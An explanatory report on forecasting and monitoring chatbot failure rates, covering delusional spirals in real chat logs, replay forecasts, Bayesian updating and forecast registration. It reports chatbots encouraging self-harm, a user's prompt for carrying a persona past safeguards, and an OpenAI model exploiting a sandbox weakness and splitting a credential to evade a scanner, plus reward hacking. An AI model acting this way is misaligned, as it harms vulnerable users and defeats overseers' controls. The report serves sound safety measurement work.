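In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned an intention to die, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models had stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because failures were likely. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-turn test from the same announcement, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as a conversation grew, while the October version stayed more stable. The effect of length can change within two months, so a developer should measure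 it again for each version, then weight the results by how many real replies come at each length.

Information from earlier sessions can also prevent failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. Without them, a request in a new chat may look harmless because the warning signs were in an old one. In tests that spread a risky situation over several chats, the company's updates improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. As with its earlier figures for real traffic, OpenAI published only the relative change.

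### The Stanford chat logs

The most detailed record of repeated harm is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users. The users or their families provided the logs and reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, had a language model label the messages accordingly, and checked every message it labelled as suicidal or violent.

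The chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

Some users carried the pattern from one session to the next themselves. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. Turning off the product's memory would not have stopped this.

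These percentages can't be read as failure rates for chatbot users in general, because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, others had appeared in news reports, and the team left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Nobody knows how many people used the same models in a similar way without coming to harm. GPT-4o also wrote most of the chatbot messages whose model the team could identify. The logs are still good evidence of how repeated harm can develop, and a developer can use them to decide which behaviours to count.

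The 19 logs also show that a large number of messages can tell us little about differences between people. One participant accounts for 31% of the messages, and two account for almost half. When message counts differ this much between users, the m in the design effect should be the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, which is about 60,000 here. For a behaviour that varies mainly between people, the 19 logs provide about as much information as six or seven logs of equal length.

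### Who keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same users' logs to estimate how much each side influenced the other. In their model, every message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so, and the effect then fades:

effect after k turns = initial strength × e^(−decay rate × k)

The effects of several messages add up, so influence accumulates when new delusional messages arrive before the old ones have faded.

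| Influence | Initial strength, in log-odds | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost disappeared within a few turns. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to keep delusions going. A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fit the chat logs much worse.

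A better fit doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the users' beliefs, since something outside the conversation, such as a lack of sleep, could have affected both the timing and the content of the messages. Mehta and colleagues could not ethically run an experiment that encouraged delusions. Their model also has no separate term for saved memory, so it doesn't explain why a delusion returns in a new chat. Still, it suggests that developers, who usually check whether a chatbot avoids a bad reply, could also insert one into the conversation and count how many turns the chatbot needs to recover. The SIM-VAIL experiments with simulated users are consistent with this, since replacing one bad reply improved the next several.

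### Changes that take weeks

Morrin and colleagues point out that a person can start using the chatbot compulsively, sleep less and withdraw from other people even if none of its replies looks unsafe. They say that many newer tests last about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A replay that generates a single new reply is even shorter. They recommend recording how many turns pass before the first warning sign. They also recommend asking people afterwards how certain they feel and how they slept, because two users can write similar messages in very different states of mind.

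Randomised trials can measure the effects of repeated chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as personal, non-personal and open-ended conversations. The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use at the start and the end, and adjusted the final scores for the initial ones. Participants were assigned at random, so the effect of a voice isn't confused with differences between the people who would have chosen it.

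But these trials compare averages, which may barely change when only a few people are harmed. In a trial with 500 people in each of two groups, a product that raises emotional dependence by two points on a five-point scale for 1% of its users would make the group averages differ by 0.02 points. That is well within the margin of error, which would be about 0.12 points if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. A developer who expects harm to be concentrated in a few users should therefore also compare how many people in each group got much worse.

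Detecting rare harms also requires many participants, however much each of them writes. By the rule of three, a developer who follows 3,000 users for a month and sees no case can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 users would develop the problem in a month. With 38 users, the limit would be about 8%. A month of observation also can't rule out a problem that takes three months to appear. Developers can shorten the wait by testing a new model with long histories or old saved notes, but this shows only how the model reacts to the history, not how a person changes while using the model.

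### Linking one person's sessions

To count failures per user, the developer has to know which sessions belong to the same person, which privacy rules often prevent for good reason. Anthropic's study of disempowerment could examine only single conversations. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, so they can't serve as a long-term record. Moore and his co-authors recommend filters that flag harmful use, but according to Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, they acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

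Short data retention makes harm look less concentrated than it is. In the concentrated month described earlier, a developer who could link sessions only within a single week would find that about 0.4% of users experience a failure in any week, averaging 1.3 failures each, whereas affected users average 2.3 over the whole month. Deleted chats, second accounts and logged-out use have a similar effect, and people who are ashamed of a conversation may be especially likely to delete it.

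The developer doesn't have to keep the conversations. A grader can label each reply soon after the user receives it, and the developer can then delete the text and store only a random code for the user and the number of replies and failures. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model to yes-or-no labels for each message and plan to release only those. Even these records are sensitive, because they may show that someone repeatedly expressed delusions, so access should be tightly restricted and the codes should expire when the forecast period ends. People also have to check a sample of the flags before the developer deletes the text, because the labels can't be corrected afterward.

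To study harm outside the chat, Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate transcripts with their consent and that researchers link these to health records, such as hospital admissions and medication changes. Identifiers would stay separate from the transcripts, and researchers would work in a secure environment. Doctors who suspected a connection with a chatbot would refer patients to the study, so the developer would still need to know how many similar users never became ill.

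## Combining the evidence and checking the forecast after release

Before a release, the developer may have several figures for the same failure, such as its rate in the previous model and its rate in a replay of real conversations. The developer may also have seen signs during training that the failure is becoming more common. To decide whether to release the model, the developer has to combine this evidence into one forecast, with a central estimate and a range that will probably contain the real rate.

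### One estimate from two rates

Emotional reliance is a useful example because both available figures were too low. In real traffic with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's grader flagged it in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies. The replay for GPT-5.4 gave 10.6. Errors in such rates are usually a matter of factors, so it makes sense to average the logarithms of the two figures:

central estimate = (old rate)^(1 − w) × (replay rate)^w

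Here w is the weight on the replay. A weight of 0.75 gives about 11 per 100,000, and a weight of 0.5 gives about 12, so the choice of weight hardly changes the estimate for this failure.

The weighting matters more when the figures disagree. For calculator hacking, the old rate was 11.0 and the replay gave 1.7. Equal weights give 4.3, and the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, averaging with equal weights mainly protects the developer against a replay that is badly wrong. It reduces the largest error from a factor of 21 to a factor of 8, though the median error is a factor of 1.6, slightly worse than the 1.5 for the replay alone.

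### How wide the range should be

A range based only on the number of flags would be much too narrow. If the replay contained 200,000 replies, a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 would mean about 21 flags, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 16 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's real rate for emotional reliance was 32.1, well above that interval. The interval accounts for chance in the sample, but not for faults in the replay software or changes in what users ask.

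The errors of earlier forecasts are a better guide. Williams and colleagues give replay forecasts for nine kinds of disallowed content in both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The largest error was a factor of 4.0, for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2, so a fivefold margin either way would have covered all 18 forecasts. The team made these forecasts retrospectively, and a developer who wanted to set a margin this way would have to replay its old releases before the new one.

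With a central estimate of 11 and a fivefold margin, the range for emotional reliance is about 2 to 55 per 100,000, which contains the real rate of 32.1. The point forecast alone would have led the developer to expect the failure to become slightly rarer, when it actually became two and a half times as common. In a product with a billion replies a day, the difference between 11 and 32.1 per 100,000 is about 211,000 failures a day.

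A fivefold margin around the replay forecast contains the real rate in 19 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, all but calculator hacking. A threefold margin contains it in 17 and narrowly misses it for emotional reliance. But all 20 forecasts came from the same software and the same release, so this is weak evidence that a fivefold margin will contain the real rate 95% of the time for the next model.

### Which failures need a higher upper limit

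The margin can vary by failure and can be wider in one direction than the other. A developer should raise the upper limit if an audit shows that the reward favours the failure, if the failure becomes more common at successive checkpoints, or if users tend to approve of it. The central estimate should usually move less, because a reward audit indicates the direction of a change much more reliably than its size. For example, if emotional reliance had doubled over the last few checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts, the developer might leave the estimate near 11 and raise the upper limit from 55 to 110.

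There were several reasons for caution about calculator hacking before GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, so some earlier reward had presumably encouraged it. It also depends on a tool, which makes it harder to replay accurately, and the two available rates differed by a factor of more than six. One simple rule for such a case is to use a range from a fifth of the lower rate to five times the higher one. That gives 0.3 to 55, which contains the actual rate of 35.2. The rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and a range that wide is of little use for planning. But the developer could have seen from it that the replay had not shown the problem to be nearly gone.

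### From a range to an occurrence rating

Engineers who use FMEA will want an occurrence rating from 1 to 10. If a rate that falls between two ratings gets the higher one, 11 per 100,000 is a 4 on Liu and Tang's scale, and the ends of the range, 2 and 55, are a 3 and a 5. The developer should record the rating as "3 to 5" and plan for a 5 until data from real use narrow the range.

Rating the midpoint would have given the same result in this case, since 32.1 is also a 4. The steps on that part of the scale are wide enough that many threefold errors don't change the rating, but some do. For example, a central estimate of 20 is a 4, but if the real rate were 60, the right rating would be 5.

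A clean replay also can't justify a 1, the lowest rating on Liu and Tang's scale. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that rate (0.5 per 100,000) is a 2 on the scale. To give a failure a 1, the developer would need other evidence, such as measured elicitation probabilities on prompts likely to trigger it.

### When severity should override the rating

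If a model writes a billion replies a day, a rate of 0.5 failures per 100,000 replies means 5,000 failures a day. Clumsy metaphors at that rate would be no reason to delay a release, but a low rating is not reassuring when the failure is encouraging someone to commit suicide. The developer should therefore list, before it sees any rates, the failures that would block a release whatever their rating. A failure could reasonably go on the list if one case could cause death or other irreversible harm and someone has produced it with a prompt that a user might realistically send.

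OpenAI acted on severity in this way with a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted the results publicly. In another task, it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

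OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. The company gives no rate for them, and it did not need one to decide to pause access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

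### Updating the forecast with real replies

After release, the developer can combine the forecast with what the grader finds in real traffic. A convenient way to do this is to express the forecast as a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities such as rates. It has a mean and a shape, and a higher shape means more confidence in the mean. The update is then simple arithmetic:

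updated mean = (shape + failures) ÷ (shape ÷ forecast mean + replies)

A forecast with a shape of 1 and a mean of 11 failures per 100,000 replies counts for as much as one failure seen in about 9,100 replies, so real data will soon outweigh it. It puts 95% of the probability between about 0.3 and 41 per 100,000, which only roughly matches the range of 2 to 55.

Suppose the grader then flags 16 of the first 50,000 replies, which is what we would expect at GPT-5.4's real rate. The updated mean is 17 ÷ 59,091, about 29 per 100,000, and the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 44. That whole interval falls within rating 4 on Liu and Tang's scale, so the developer can now replace "3 to 5" with a single rating.

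A developer who was too confident in the original forecast would learn more slowly. The table compares forecasts with shapes of 1 and 10, each with a mean of 11. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Shape | 95% range before release | Estimate after 16 failures in 50,000 replies | Estimate after 160 failures in 500,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 41 | 29 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 to 19 | 18 | 29 |

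The formula assumes that replies are independent. If many come from the same users, the developer can divide both the failures and the replies by the design effect before updating. With a design effect of 3, the 16 failures count as about 5.3 failures in 16,700 replies, and the updated mean is about 25.

### What to measure after release

The basic check is to label a random sample of real replies with the grader that produced the forecast. The grader's instructions and everything else that affects the labels have to stay the same. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspects that it comes from the software that removes personal details from conversations. That software may cause false flags, possibly more for one model than for another, and keeping the grader unchanged doesn't correct for this.

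The developer also has to count failures at the same point in the system as the forecast does. OpenAI forecasts failures in what the model writes before other safeguards act on it, and expects the rate that users experience to be lower. If the forecast covers the model's raw output and the later count covers only what reached users, the forecast will look too high even when it was right.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a grader that reads the chain of thought may flag fewer failures even if the model fails just as often. If flags fall after such an upgrade, the developer should check the search log or another record that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

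A random sample gives the rate but will miss very rare events, so the developer may also want a monitor that covers far more traffic. OpenAI has added one to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Such a monitor can find a severe case that a sample of 700,000 replies would probably not contain. The developer should still estimate the rate from the random sample and regularly audit that sample for new kinds of failure.

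Rates for separate groups of users also matter, because a large increase among people in crisis may barely change the average. The groups should be the same ones used in the forecast, identified by the same classifier. Otherwise the developer could choose whichever group happened to look best or worst.

If the failure rate changes but the model's weights have not, the developer can find the reason by replaying a fixed set of prompts through the current product every week. Suppose the rate in real use doubles from 30 to 60 per 100,000. If the rate on the fixed prompts also doubles, the cause is probably a change in the product, such as a new system prompt or a tool that has started returning errors. If the rate on the fixed prompts stays at 30, users are probably sending different prompts. A dated log of every change to the system prompt, tools and safeguards makes the cause much easier to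 find.

### Variation from week to week

One week of data is a poor test of a forecast. Williams and colleagues compared how much each failure rate varied between weeks under the same GPT-5-series model with how much it changed between adjacent releases. The median variation was larger within a release than between releases, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger.

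The researchers caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, which could account for some of the weekly variation. They excluded weeks with less than half the usual amount of data. They also excluded GPT-5.4 because its data did not cover a comparable part of its time in use.

Chance must also explain some of the variation. The team sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 over nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if it spread them evenly. Its grader flagged self-harm failures at a rate of 5.6 per 100,000 replies, so an average week would contain about 0.8 flags. Going from one flag to two would double the weekly rate even if the model and its users stayed the same.

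Weekly counts are large enough to show real changes in common failures, such as lying about tools. For rare failures, it is better to combine several weeks of counts before judging the forecast. The developer should also try to avoid major product changes during the measurement window, or report the rates before and after each change separately.

### Complaints and incident reports

Users noticed the goblins in ChatGPT, and complaints can reveal other failures that no grader was looking for. But the number of complaints depends on much more than the number of failures:

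complaints = failures × share that users notice × share of those that users report

In a hypothetical month, 10,000 false claims to have searched might lead to 20 complaints, because few users check the log and even fewer complain. If a newspaper then reports on the problem, the next month might bring 200 complaints about the same number of failures. Other failures, such as flattery, may lead to no complaints at all.

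Public incident databases have the same problem. They also lack a denominator and favour severe and unusual events. Reports may increase because failures have become more common, more people are using the product, or journalists have become more interested.

A developer can estimate the share of failures that users report by checking how many failures in its random sample drew complaints. If users complained about 2 of 1,000 confirmed failures, the reporting share is about 0.2%, so 20 complaints suggest about 10,000 failures. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two complaints, and the reporting share can change suddenly.

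Complaints are more reliable as a source of test prompts. OpenAI tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error. Its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports whether the new model repeats the reported error and whether it makes any error at all. OpenAI warns that these conversations don't represent ordinary traffic. The test therefore shows whether the new model has fixed known mistakes, but developers still need the random sample to estimate how often it makes mistakes of any kind.

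### Scoring the forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether it got the direction of change right. For emotional reliance, the replay predicted a fall from 12.6 to 10.6, but the rate rose. Release decisions often depend on direction, but this score doesn't distinguish tiny changes from large ones.

Multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so the forecast of 10.6 against a real rate of 32.1 has an error of 3.0. A forecast three times too high would have the same error, although for a severe failure the developer would much rather be too high. Williams and colleagues use this measure for most of their results because large multiplicative errors change how much harm a developer should expect.

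The statistical tests used the log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability that the forecast gave the observed count. On average, a forecaster scores best by stating the true rate, so there is no gain in shading a forecast up or down. The log-likelihood can also score a forecast that covers a range of rates. Suppose 50,000 replies contain 16 failures. A point forecast of exactly 11 per 100,000 gives that count a probability of about 0.014%, while a gamma forecast with shape 1 and mean 11 per 100,000 gives it about 1.1%, nearly 80 times as much.

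The wider gamma forecast does worse than the point forecast when the central estimate is right. If the sample had contained five failures, close to the 5.5 expected, the point forecast would have given that count a probability of 17% and the gamma forecast 6.7%. This loss of a factor of 2.6 seems acceptable, since the gamma forecast gains a factor of 80 when the estimate is bad.

Over many forecasts, the developer can also check how often the real rate fell inside the stated range. If 90% ranges contain the real rate only 60% of the time, future ranges should be wider. If the 90% ranges always contain it, they are probably too wide to be useful.

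### Registering and publishing forecasts

These scores mean little if the forecaster can choose the grader, the window or the scoring rule after seeing the result. Registration guards against this by keeping a dated copy of the forecast that nobody can alter unnoticed, preferably held by someone outside the company. The copy should include the definition of each failure, the grader's instructions, the population, the window, the ranges, the scoring rule and the result that would make the developer reconsider the release.

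A developer can correct a registered forecast as long as it keeps the old version. Williams and colleagues kept the same categories, measurement window, scoring rule and tests when they revised their GPT-5.4 predictions, so readers can compare the March and April forecasts directly.

OpenAI has published rate forecasts with several models in 2026, beginning with GPT-5.4 in March. It called the first forecasts a pilot and said it used them mainly to check for worrying increases. Williams and colleagues later published the outcomes. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warned of "significant biases" in some estimates, which it could not check fairly later.

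OpenAI forecast that moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would raise disallowed sexual content from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 replies and lower poor replies on mental health from about 30 to 20. It called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, about two could pass by chance. There was also no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this is only mildly reassuring after the large underestimate for GPT-5.4.

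OpenAI has published a check of one of the Sol forecasts. The simulation predicted that Sol would show more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's employees used it for coding. OpenAI says that monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size, but it gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast and the check were not entirely independent.

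The September card for GPT-6 Astra gives counts for the same kind of work. In 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or about 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks. The gap is too large to be chance. In April, OpenAI reported 10 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, but the monitor then tracked 6 categories of misbehaviour instead of 11, and the tasks came from different traffic. The higher September rates therefore don't show that serious misbehaviour had become much more common.

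Anthropic has also published rates in its study of disempowerment, but they describe past conversations. Forecasts from different developers would be comparable only if each developer published the previous model's measured rate, a predicted range for the new one and, in the next system card, the outcome under the same definition. OpenAI says that in future cards it will prioritise being able to validate its earlier estimates.
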